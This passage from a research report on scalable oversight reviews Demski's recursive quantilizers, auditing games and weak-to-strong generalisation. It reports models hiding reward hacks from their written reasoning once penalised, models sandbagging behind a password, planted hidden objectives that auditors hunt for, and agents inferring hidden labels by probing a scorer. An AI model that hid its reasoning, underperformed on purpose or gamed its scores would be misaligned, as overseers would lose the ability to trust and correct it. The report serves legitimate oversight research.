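Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving, when it was probably getting worse. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as their signs in the solutions, silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The exact figures come from a small run that did not produce a released model, so they may not hold elsewhere.

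The model behaved much as Saunders feared a learner would when an honest explanation lowers its score. Process-level feedback can correct a learner only if the learner trains on it, but training on judgements of its visible reasoning also rewards the learner for hiding what the judge dislikes. The visible reasoning therefore becomes less trustworthy as developers train on it more. Google presents the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

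The reasoning stays useful for detection if developers don't train on it. If the head of personnel reads that the assistant is counting on her liking for the word "structured", the developers can change how she sees the plans or discard that version of the assistant. But to keep the reasoning useful, they can't mark the thought as wrong and train on the mark, which is what Demski had in mind. Even discarding versions puts some pressure on the reasoning, because developers may end up keeping the version that wrote the least. That pressure is probably much weaker than a penalty on every training example, since it acts only a few times.

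### How complete is the written reasoning?

The Google figures also roughly measure how faithfully written reasoning reflects what a model does. At the beginning of training, before the penalty had much effect, the model already left about one hack in nine out of its reasoning. At the end, it still mentioned nearly two thirds. Someone who read the reasoning behind every solution would therefore have caught most hacks even in the run with the penalty, but could not have told from the reasoning alone how many they had missed.

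These percentages cover only hacks that the researchers could identify by other means. They would not include the biased hiring formula, because nobody can recognise it from the solution. Informed oversight matters most for faults like that, but a judge has to trust that the learner's reasoning is complete.

A model that can choose what to write in its reasoning could also leave things out deliberately. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a test of how well models can control their chains of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. The ability to control reasoning doesn't show that a model uses it to deceive, but people can no longer trust the text on the grounds that the model couldn't have written anything else.

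### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers test whether people can detect a fault that a model doesn't reveal by planting one and asking others to look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking and asked four teams to investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams detected the objective. This is the best evidence so far that people can judge something about a learner beyond its individual answers.

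*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test, on which the auditors did badly. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability, for example to pass a safety test by seeming too weak to be dangerous. One team trained five models, two of which performed worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team was allowed to give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try any prompts they liked, and use *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

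The auditors classified one model out of five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging. The transcripts misled them most, because the odd habits made innocent results look suspicious. The probes did better and correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors found the probe results hard to interpret and trust.

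In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, exposing the one they had missed. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still got three of the five wrong. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer can make a model show its full ability without anyone understanding why it was holding back, provided that someone can supply a correct answer to train on.

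The harmless decoys probably explain much of the difference between the two games. The four teams in the earlier game faced no decoys, so they had to find out what was wrong with a model, not whether anything was wrong. An overseer has to decide whether anything is wrong every time she approves a learner, and if she is too suspicious, she will reject good learners along with bad ones. The earlier game had only one model and the later one had only one team of auditors, so neither gives a reliable success rate.

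Accurate audits would save a lot of work. The two phases took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, the 300 verdicts needed to test a learning method at the second meta-level would take about seven years of full-time work, instead of the 6,750 years needed to read random plans. Auditing for one known kind of fault is easier than auditing for every kind, so the true saving would be smaller. But the main problem is that these auditors did worse than chance.

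### When tools find the evidence and the auditor misses it

Human auditors are scarce and can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later researchers have mostly replaced them with AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first hypotheses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

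Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare auditing tools on a larger scale. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing programs that appear to work only because they contain the expected test results. Most of the models had learned not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, and an overseer who had to act on the answer couldn't use it.

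| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many opening phrases that the model had to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Many simulated messages from users, written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many passages of plain text, continued by the model | 58.0% |

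The three best tools make the model write in unusual formats, where it may reveal what it has learned to hide in conversation. None of them examines the model's internals. Tools that do helped with some of the easier models, but on average they made the agent perform slightly worse on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained hardest not to confess.

This is discouraging for Demski's hope of better transparency, but the tools often found the evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool picked out internal features connected with the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but didn't check whether the model was writing the test answers into its programs. For another model, which grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, the transcripts described the habit directly, but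 the agents mistook it for flattery. Other agents hardly used their tools, or followed misleading evidence, as when the honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right hypothesis is hard. People may well have the same difficulty. Suppose a tool showed the head of personnel that the assistant's formula depended heavily on gaps between jobs. She could easily confirm that this disadvantages parents if someone suggested it, but she might never think of it herself. Making such suggestions would be a good use for a critic or an opposing debater, because she could check them against the tool's output.

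These results may underestimate what auditors can do now, because much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are available. They may also overestimate it, because planting a behaviour with a short round of extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A fault that grew gradually throughout training could be more diffuse and harder to find.

### Testing the judge's understanding

However good a tool is, it helps only if people study what it shows. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the people responsible for AI research are losing track of it because there is so much of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most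 of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved the results. A person can do all of that without understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

They propose testing the people through a *comprehension audit*, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the team responsible for it. The team has to explain the work without help from AI. No single person must know everything, but someone on the team must understand each important part. If the team fails, work on that piece stops until they can explain it, and after repeated failures the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything.

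There is some reason to expect comprehension audits to change how people judge. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. They also cite randomised experiments from 2026 in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were, on average, not significantly faster. But nobody has yet shown that comprehension audits make approvals more accurate. A reason to be careful may not be enough, since a bonus for correct answers did not prevent confirmation bias in the study by Recchia and colleagues.

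A person can also understand a piece of work without knowing what the learner knows about it. The head of personnel could explain every weight in the biased formula to an auditor and pass, because nothing in the formula mentions parental leave. The proposal requires a deep understanding of a project's design, code and process, and good familiarity with its results. But it doesn't require the team to explain a model's internal workings or behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. A stricter standard would fail everyone, since nobody can yet give such explanations reliably. The team that trained the hiring assistant could therefore pass without explaining why the assistant preferred that formula to the other 9,999.

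## Can feedback given at a few levels serve for all of them?

If people can't explain why a learner preferred one formula to 9,999 others, they will struggle even more to judge the method that trained the learner, or the method that chose that method. Demski's levels continue without end, so people can only comment on the lowest ones. In 2020 he proposed a design in which feedback on those levels might be enough. A single learner would handle every level and apply what people told it about one level to all the others.

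### What the design had to do

Demski started from a list of criteria, which he revised in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. The main ones are:

- *No perfect feedback* means that the learner must allow for any single verdict being wrong. It should also be able to reinterpret verdicts, for example by learning that the head of personnel judges worse just before lunch, or that she sometimes says "weird" when she means "bad".
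- *No perfect loss function* means that nobody has to supply a score that is safe to optimise. (A loss function is a value function in which lower is better.)
- *Learning at all levels* means that people can also correct how the learner learns values, and how it learns to learn them.
- *Sharing between levels* means that a lesson from one level counts at the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at nearly all of them.
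- *Whole-process feedback* means that people can object to any part of the learner's reasoning, including the part that handles their objections.

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), Demski accepts that people can give explicit feedback at only so many levels. Sharing between levels is meant to make up for this limit. Without it, the learner would stay very uncertain about the higher levels. Learning at the lower levels would then be almost impossible too, because a learner that doesn't know how to learn from feedback can't get much out of it.

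Some of the aims conflict. Demski wanted people to always be able to correct the system, which he called *robust listening*. But a learner that is free to reinterpret what people say can explain away any correction.

### The first recursive quantilizer

In Demski's first formal model, every object contains an output (such as a hiring plan), a value function, a safe distribution and a setting for how hard to optimise. A quantilizer takes the value function from one object, the safe distribution from another and the optimisation setting from a third, and produces a new object. Each of those three objects comes from an earlier quantilization with three inputs of its own, and so on, so a tree with five levels needs 243 starting objects.

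Demski looked for a distribution over objects that reproduces itself. If the developers draw three objects from it and quantilize, the new object follows the same distribution. Adding another level changes nothing, so one distribution can represent infinitely many levels. Many distributions have this property, including useless and dangerous ones. The starting objects determine which one the process reaches, so human feedback has to guide the choice of those objects. If the head of personnel rejects a plan, a value function or a way of scoring value functions, the learner lowers the probability of starting distributions that tend to produce objects containing the rejected item.

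Demski soon decided that this model failed two of his criteria. The rule for turning feedback into a correction never changed, so the learner could not really reinterpret feedback. If it learned that the head of personnel says "fine" when she is too busy to read a plan, it would still count each earlier "fine" as approval.

In the model, feedback on the final distribution also did not cover the starting objects. A malicious starting object could select innocent-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear from the tree, so people who examined the final distribution would never see it. They could rule it out directly at the start, but the learner would draw no general lesson from their objection because nothing above the object had selected it.

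### Systems that answer questions about each other

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, question-answering systems replace the objects. The developers can ask such a system how to fill eight engineering jobs, but they can also ask it for a value function to judge question-answering systems, or for a safe distribution over them. The process runs as follows:

1. People supply a first safe distribution over systems and a first value function, which takes their recorded feedback literally.
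2. A quantilizer uses these to select better systems.
3. The developers draw two of the selected systems independently. One supplies the next value function and the other supplies the next safe distribution.
4. The quantilizer selects again, and the process repeats until another round makes no difference.

No system judges itself, because the value function always comes from a separately drawn system. The recorded feedback includes ordinary questions with good answers, systems that people have marked as acceptable or bad, and reasoning steps they have marked as bad. The first round applies all of this feedback literally, so every correction has some effect. Later rounds can reinterpret it to fit what people meant. Demski hoped this would combine robust listening with free reinterpretation.

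A practical version would alternate between quantilizing and training an imitation of the result that takes less compute to run, much like iterated amplification. In amplification, however, a person makes the final decision in every round, which may limit the system to problems that people know how to split. Demski wanted the system to be able to adopt better ways of reasoning than people's own, provided that people's feedback supported the change.

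He already doubted that quantilizers were the right tool. He worried about the risk that builds up over repeated rounds, and also that systems with the correct values are too rare. Suppose one system in 1,000 fits people's feedback closely, but one in 100 has a different, equally coherent set of values that would be catastrophic. To find the good systems, q has to be 0.001. The bound on the probability of catastrophe is c/q, where c is the share of catastrophic systems, so it comes to 0.01/0.001 = 10. This guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1. A commenter on the post suggested starting from a system that is already good and sampling only small changes to it, so that catastrophic changes would have to be rare only among small changes. But a small change can reverse the value function, or make the system prefer a successor whose value function is reversed.

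### Following one verdict through the levels

Demski counts plans as the first level, the value function as the second, and the way of learning the value function as the third. If the head of personnel tells the assistant to give less weight to anything she approves late on a Friday, she is giving third-level feedback. She is telling it how to learn from her verdicts, rather than judging a plan or saying which plans are good.

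Her comment is added to the recorded feedback, and the first value function now gives lower scores to systems that treat her Friday approvals like any others, so the quantilizer tends to drop them. Demski argues that feedback can be shared across levels because each system has to be compact and still answer questions about every level, so it can't store a separate rule for each level. A system that misjudges Friday approvals probably has a flaw that also affects its other answers, such as a poor understanding of tired people. If the quantilizer drops that system, the replacements should be better at those other questions too.

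The comment is also an example of how to judge a way of learning values, which is a fourth-level skill. A good system must have a fourth level that could have produced the comment, a fifth level that would rate such a fourth level highly, and so on. The first value function also gives higher scores to systems whose own value functions resemble it, which is meant to preserve the lesson in later rounds.

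This is a good reason to expect the feedback to spread, but not to expect it to spread correctly. From her comment alone, a system could learn either to discount people who are tired or to discount the head of personnel whenever it finds a reason to.

### If people stop at level five

Demski stressed that the design has to be able to handle feedback at every level but doesn't require it. Shah asked what the point of that was if people never gave any at the higher levels. He asked whether Demski would be happy with the same proposal limited to five levels, supposing people were basically unable to give feedback at level six or above.

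Demski said that it would depend on the reason, and that some reasons would significantly change his mind. He considered a mild one, that people can't hold six levels in working memory. A system that extrapolated from people's behaviour in the obvious way would learn to be as confused at level six as they are. Demski wanted to teach the system instead to reason as if it had received the feedback people would give with more working memory, as long as people agreed that the extra memory would make them better judges.

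He also thought that behaviour at one level is evidence about the next level up. If the head of personnel always checks references before she trusts a CV, she would probably endorse a rule requiring it. But people have habits they don't endorse, so the system would need examples of when this inference fails. One example is the experiment in which people endorsed deterrence but largely ignored it when they chose a punishment.

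Some feedback applies directly to every level, so it needs no inference. If a person teaches the system to take account of uncertainty, that lesson applies to plans, value functions and ways of learning value functions. A rule against reasoning that aims to manipulate the judge also applies at every level. This seems to be Demski's most convincing reply, but it covers only faults that look alike at every level.

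The appeal to working memory is less convincing, because working memory probably isn't what stops people. In the study of criteria drift, participants lacked knowledge of how the system would behave. If people lack the knowledge to judge a method, the system can't predict what they would have said by modeling them with better memories.

Demski also wanted all the levels because the same problems, such as manipulation of the judge, had turned up at each level he looked at, and each time it was tempting to move the problem up to the next level. He hoped a theory covering every level would solve them in general. He compared this with Bayes' law, which is worth having in a form that works for any evidence even if people only ever meet a few kinds.

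### A fixed method that is good enough

Shah doubted that developers need anything so general, because a crude training method can produce a less crude system. For example, developers usually assume *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the chance that a person picks an option rises exponentially with its value, as in the comparison formula at the beginning of this report. The assumption is false, but a language model trained this way can still learn to respond to what people mean and apply that skill at any level.

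Shah would aim for a modest property and preserve it as the system changes. One candidate is *corrigibility*, which roughly means that the system helps people to correct it. A safer one is that the system acts by itself only in approved situations. The hiring assistant might write advertisements by itself but fall back on a standard procedure whenever a task involves pay. If the list of approved situations were too short, the assistant would be less useful but not dangerous, and the developers could extend the list as they learned more. Shah accepted that this works only if the developers can notice a failure and can still fix it.

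Demski thought any fixed way of interpreting feedback would break down in a powerful enough system. Boltzmann rationality implies that the most common choice is the best one. If people choose a flawed plan over a sound one 80% of the time, the formula rates the flawed plan higher by about 1.4 units of the judge's noise, and more data of the same kind only makes that estimate more certain. Shah agreed that a fixed method would fail eventually, but he expected it to work for systems well beyond human ability, and thought people could use those systems to help design the next method.

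They disagreed mainly about whether developers can tell how capable a system is. Demski's example was GPT-3, which imitated writers of every ability, so its output seldom showed the best it could do. If a system is more capable than its developers think, they may be using a method that no longer works. Shah replied that developers can inspect and test the system during training, and that a good technique might keep working as computing power grew by many orders of magnitude. Neither had evidence that could settle this. In practice, developers have stayed closer to Shah's approach, since they still train reward models using a fixed formula for interpreting people's choices.

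### Early mistakes and starting again

A system that learns how to interpret feedback can also learn to ignore it. Suppose the head of personnel tells the assistant in its first week to disregard her remarks about the law, because the legal department handles those. A year later she complains that a pay rule looks illegal, and the assistant disregards her. Shah called this *lock-in*, and he thought every system that learns at all levels faces a dilemma. Either the order of feedback matters, and early mistakes can become permanent, or it doesn't, and the system can't use early feedback to understand later feedback better.

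Demski's solution was to restart the training whenever new feedback arrives. All the feedback so far goes into one pool, and the first round takes every item literally, so the complaint about the pay rule counts against the rule whatever the head of personnel said in the first week. The systems this round produces interpret the whole pool a little better and select the next systems, which do the same in turn. After some number of rounds, the developers stop, collect more feedback, and start again from the beginning. The order in which people gave feedback no longer matters, and the final systems still use the best available interpretation of all of it.

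Demski admitted that retraining a large model after every comment would be impractical. He suggested restarting often at first and approximating the ideal later. He also warned against running many rounds on little feedback, since a system that is confident in its interpretation may stop responding to further feedback. But he did not know how to tell when a system was approaching that point.

Shah still thought that the first few pieces of feedback could lock in a bad interpretation. Demski seems to be right that they wouldn't, because after a restart no piece of feedback comes first. But restarting doesn't protect against a mistake that runs through the whole pool of feedback. If the head of personnel has approved the illegal pay formula 20 times, every restart begins by rewarding it. Later rounds can correct this only if the systems have learned enough from other sources to identify her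 approvals as mistakes.

### Students that do better than their teachers

The design therefore needs learners that have better judgment than the feedback they trained on. Researchers have studied this since 2023 as *weak-to-strong generalisation*. A weak model stands in for the human judge and labels examples, and a stronger model trains on the labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the original result by Collin Burns and colleagues, who trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two.

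The usual measure is the share of the gap recovered, which is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of the team spent a week tuning four earlier methods on the task of predicting which chat response people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 0.97.

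Unlike overseers, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how well these matched the correct labels. Some agents used this to work out hidden labels, by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The methods also didn't always transfer to other tasks. Of the two that the researchers tried elsewhere, one worked on both mathematics and code, and the other only on mathematics. When the researchers adapted a third method for Anthropic's production training of a much larger model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

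Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, concentrated on which of the teacher's labels to believe. They trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each answer was right, and then trained the student only on the answers it trusted most. With a teacher of 0.6 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, the scores were:

| | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
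|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 0% |
| Student trained on a random selection of the teacher's answers | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Student trained on the most trusted answers | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Student trained on the same number of correct answers | 87.0% | 39.9% |

Trusted answers beat the official ones in chess mainly because of which puzzles the network selected. With the official solutions to those puzzles, the student still scored 43.6%. A random selection with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%, so the network's preference for easier puzzles doesn't explain the gain. Some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were also stronger than the official solution, which helped a little. The gains built up over several rounds in which each student taught a larger one, and the last student solved 48.2% of the puzzles.

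In the general-knowledge results, training on the teacher's answers mostly brought out what the student already knew. Before it had seen any labels, the student was far better than its teacher, and by the usual measure it would already have recovered 78% of the gap. This is encouraging for object-level questions, since a learner may well know more about pay law than the head of personnel does. It is less clear that a learner already knows what people would want at level six.

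More feedback from a weak teacher can stop helping the student or even harm it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives that the student improves at first, then reaches a ceiling set by the noise in the teacher's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites experiments in which adding labels eventually destroyed the student's advantage, presumably because it had learned to copy its teacher's errors.

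The student's earlier training also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models scarce, noisy or indirect rewards. Some models quickly reached the highest training reward but had only memorised the answers, while others improved slowly and learned something general. Models generalised from these weak rewards only if they had first been trained on written-out reasoning. This fits Demski's view that teaching a learner how to reason helps it learn more from other feedback, although these models learned from examples of reasoning, not from people correcting the models' own reasoning.

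### From easy questions to hard ones

Feedback at low levels also has to work for questions that people can't judge at all. The nearest evidence concerns *easy-to-hard generalisation*, where a model is trained on easy examples and tested on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). In 2024 Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found that easy-to-hard generalisation did not necessarily work for models that produce answers, but could work for reward models. That would help oversight, because a reward model does the judging.

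Kordi and colleagues then tested the idea in more detail. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, split each dataset into ten groups from easiest to hardest, and trained models on one group at a time. The training helped most on neighbouring groups. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the models did worse than with no training. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might generalise further.

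They also found that how hard people consider a question is mostly unrelated to how hard it is for models. A question's school grade, for example, poorly predicted how often models got it right. The head of personnel therefore can't tell from her own sense of difficulty how far her feedback has to generalize. A case that seems to her only slightly harder than the ones she has judged may be much harder for the assistant.

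*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a further doubt about relying on generalisation to research tasks with no clear right answer. It attributes models' good writing to human feedback, or models' critiques of their own work, on similar tasks, rather than to skills carried over from checkable tasks. On research that people can't judge reliably, such feedback and critiques would also be unreliable.

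All of these experiments stay at one level. Their hard questions are of the same kind as their easy ones, whereas a distribution over plans is a different kind of thing from a plan. The closest test of such a change is by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose trust functions carried over well from one set of multiple-choice questions to another but became less accurate when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. If changing the format reduces accuracy, changing the level may well do so too.

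### Working out what the judge believed

Demski's other requirement was that the learner reinterpret feedback, and several methods now do this in a limited way. A simple one gives each judge a reliability number β. The judge's chance of choosing the better response is then 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is the gap in quality between the responses. If g is one unit, a judge with a β of 2 chooses correctly 88% of the time, and a judge with a β of 0.5 only 62%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that β stays the same in every context. For example, a head of personnel who is excellent on salaries but very poor on employment law would get one β for both.

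*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the formula for how closely a judge's feedback should match her real preferences. The resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy, which judges often fail to check. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each person's reliability and the true preferences together, from how everyone's verdicts fit together. This can identify one careless judge among several careful ones, but it would probably treat an error they all share as the truth.

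The boldest version, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), can reverse a judge's verdict. It gives each comparison a weight w, the probability that the label reports the true preference instead of its opposite. Suppose the model being trained assigns an 80% probability to the judge truly preferring the response she chose. The method then predicts her label with probability 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w). With w = 1 the model learns from the label as usual, with w = 0.5 it learns nothing, and with w = 0 it learns that she prefers the other response. This is a small-scale version of Demski's free reinterpretation and carries the same danger, since a system that sets the weights badly could turn an objection into approval.

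Knowing what the judge believed she saw is a better reason to reinterpret her verdict. In an early experiment, people approved when a simulated robot hand appeared to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as feedback on what people believed had happened, so that the robot learns to value grasping the ball rather than placing its hand in front of it.

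In their theory, the true value of a piece of work is Σλᵢrᵢ, where λᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and rᵢ is how much the judge likes that feature. The judge's score is Σεᵢrᵢ, where εᵢ is how strongly she believes the feature is present. If the learner knows her beliefs, it can use her scores to find each rᵢ, then value the work by the features actually present.

In one of their examples, a judge gives 2 points to a program that works but has a security flaw she didn't notice. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her scores are compatible with any attitude to flaws, and the learner could even infer that she likes them. But suppose she notices a flaw in another program that works equally well, and gives it −3 points. The flaw must have lowered its score by 5 points. Given that she missed the flaw in the first program, the learner can now correct that program's score from 2 to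 −3.

This could catch errors that sampling and extra checking by the same judge would miss. The head of personnel has never heard of the pay law, but she has rejected other rules because they were illegal. If the learner treats "breaks the law" as a single feature, it can infer from those rejections that she would object to the pay formula too. It can't infer this if it treats each law as a separate feature. Lang and Forré's condition for recovering her values requires that she sometimes notice each kind of fault that can occur, so whether the condition is met depends on how broadly a kind is defined.

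The learner also has to know the law and know that the evaluator doesn't. Lang and Forré suggest taking the true features from inside a capable model. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they would tell the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe these ideas as preliminary and report no experiments. The earlier version's blind spots might not match the evaluator's.

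Reinterpretation also cannot recover a preference that the person never had. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some verdicts are weak evidence of what a person prefers and others are no evidence, because the person had no preference and answered anyway. Answering without a preference may become common at high levels, where someone asked to compare two ways of learning values may pick one just to finish the form.

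### Feedback on every part of the learner

Demski returned to the problem in 2024 with *complete feedback*, part of his series *Pointing at Normativity*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people can comment only on some things, such as outputs, and the learner forms its own explanation of their comments. One explanation is that whatever people reward is good. No reward can rule out this explanation, because it correctly predicts every reward, including those the learner gets by manipulating people. With complete feedback, people could comment on anything inside the learner, so they could reject the explanation itself.

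The learner would accept all feedback it has already received, but would not have to trust feedback it expects in the future. People would train it to recognise *legitimate* feedback, which excludes anything it obtained by manipulation. It would then have no reason to manipulate people, since it would not count the resulting feedback as evidence.

One objection is that training keeps rewarding accurate predictions, so the learner may rebuild whatever people remove. Something similar happened in the run where Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. Words about hacking became rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking became more common in the solutions. Demski thinks complete feedback is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because people still have to recognise the explanations they should reject. The head of personnel could comment on level six, but she might not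 know which explanations to reject there.

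## Do errors shrink or grow as levels are added?

When people fail to reject a bad plan or a bad explanation, the next level is trained on their mistake. Later levels may correct it, pass it on or make it worse. For quantilizers, simple arithmetic gives the worst case. For other schemes, researchers have made some measurements, mostly with AI models in place of people.

### Quantilizing repeatedly

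Suppose one system in a million in the safe distribution is catastrophic (c = 0.000001), and each stage keeps the best-scoring tenth (q = 0.1). After one stage the risk is at most c/q, or 1 in 100,000. The risk after that depends on where the next stage gets its safe distribution.

If the next stage draws from the previous stage's output, it may start with a risk of c/q, and dividing by q again gives c/q². After n stages the bound is c/qⁿ. With these numbers, the bound reaches 1 at the sixth stage, so it no longer guarantees anything.

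If people instead vet a new distribution for every stage, each stage adds at most c/q, and n stages add at most nc/q. This bound reaches 1 only after 100,000 stages. But by the rule of three, people would need to see 3 million new draws without a catastrophe at each stage to establish that c is 1 in a million.

In the best case, each distribution is twice as safe as the one before. The stages then add at most c/q, c/(2q), c/(4q) and so on, so the total never exceeds 2c/q, however many stages there are.

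| Stages | Each stage draws from the last one's output | People vet a new distribution each time | Each distribution is twice as safe as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.0015% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.004% | 0.0019% |
| 6 | no guarantee | 0.006% | 0.0020% |
| 100 | no guarantee | 0.1% | 0.0020% |

The recursive quantilizer draws two systems at each stage, and either can spoil the next stage, which roughly doubles the totals in the last two columns.

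In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski worried that repeated quantilization would weaken the bound until nothing was left. He hoped that better value functions would detect catastrophes that earlier stages could only guard against by optimising less, so that the total risk would be negligible. But he did not know how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

If each stage keeps a share q of all systems and a share s of the catastrophic ones, it multiplies the frequency of catastrophic systems by s/q. With q = 0.1, the risk rises tenfold if all the catastrophic systems survive, stays the same if a tenth survive, and halves if one in 20 survives. To reduce the risk, the value function therefore has to reject catastrophic systems more often than the rest. If it rewards what makes them catastrophic, as the hiring assistant's value function rewards rules that screen out future parents,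 s will be close to 1.

### The basin of attraction

Demski described the condition for success as staying within a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. For the recursive quantilizer, every safe distribution has to give good systems a non-negligible probability, and every value function has to contain enough of the right principles to correct the mistakes that random selection introduces. If both conditions hold, each stage can improve on the last.

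For example, one stage might happen to select a hiring assistant that no longer checks references. If its value function still favours reliable evidence about candidates, the next stage will probably bring the checks back. If the value function has lost that preference too, nothing inside or outside the process would lead later stages to restore the checks, and they may drop other safeguards as well.

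Whether a system starts inside the basin depends on how much human feedback it has received. Demski expected that a system with very little feedback would produce nonsense after a few stages. With a moderate amount, it might develop the right aims, but it might also become highly capable with the wrong ones. It would reliably end up aligned only with enough feedback. A system with a moderate amount of feedback may therefore be more dangerous than one with very little.

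The comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II* propose several repairs:

- *Search only near the current system.* This is the earlier suggestion to sample only small changes.
- *Require each stage to improve.* The new system should do better on example questions, reason more safely, and supply a better value function and a better safe distribution.
- *Stop otherwise.* If a stage can't safely rule out the current and earlier systems as candidates, the process ends there.
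- *Reduce the risk each time.* For instance, every new system might have to halve the chance of catastrophe.

The last column of the table shows the effect of halving the risk. The other repairs make the process more likely to stop early, which sacrifices some capability but may be worth it.

All of these repairs rely on risk estimates from earlier stages. To search only near the current system, developers need a measure of closeness under which nearby systems are safe. They could compare the systems' answers, then the answers of the systems' successors, and so on, but sampling gets harder with each generation they add. Requiring improvement doesn't avoid the problem, because developers would be measuring improvement with the current system's value function. One bad risk estimate anywhere in the chain can lead to a catastrophe.

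Suppose the first system recognises every kind of catastrophe except one, which makes up a tenth of the original risk. The estimated risk halves at each stage as required, but the unrecognised risk stays at one system in ten million and in the worst case adds 0.0001% to the total risk per stage. After 20 stages these additions come to 0.002%, as much as the limit for all other risks, and they keep accumulating. If each stage draws from the previous stage's output and the value function favours systems that would cause the unrecognised catastrophe, the unrecognised risk can instead grow tenfold per stage.

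### Chains of overseers

Other schemes have no such bound, but researchers can estimate how often each step works and use that to calculate how often the whole scheme works. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) does this for a chain in which a trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win 10 of every 11 games. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes comparing chatbots' answers. It also had two ratings in each of four games, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

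In their model, an AI's rating in each of a game's two roles rises linearly with its general ability, once it is good enough to play at all and until it plays so well that more ability makes no difference. The slopes differ between games and between roles, so an overseer with less general ability can still be the stronger player.

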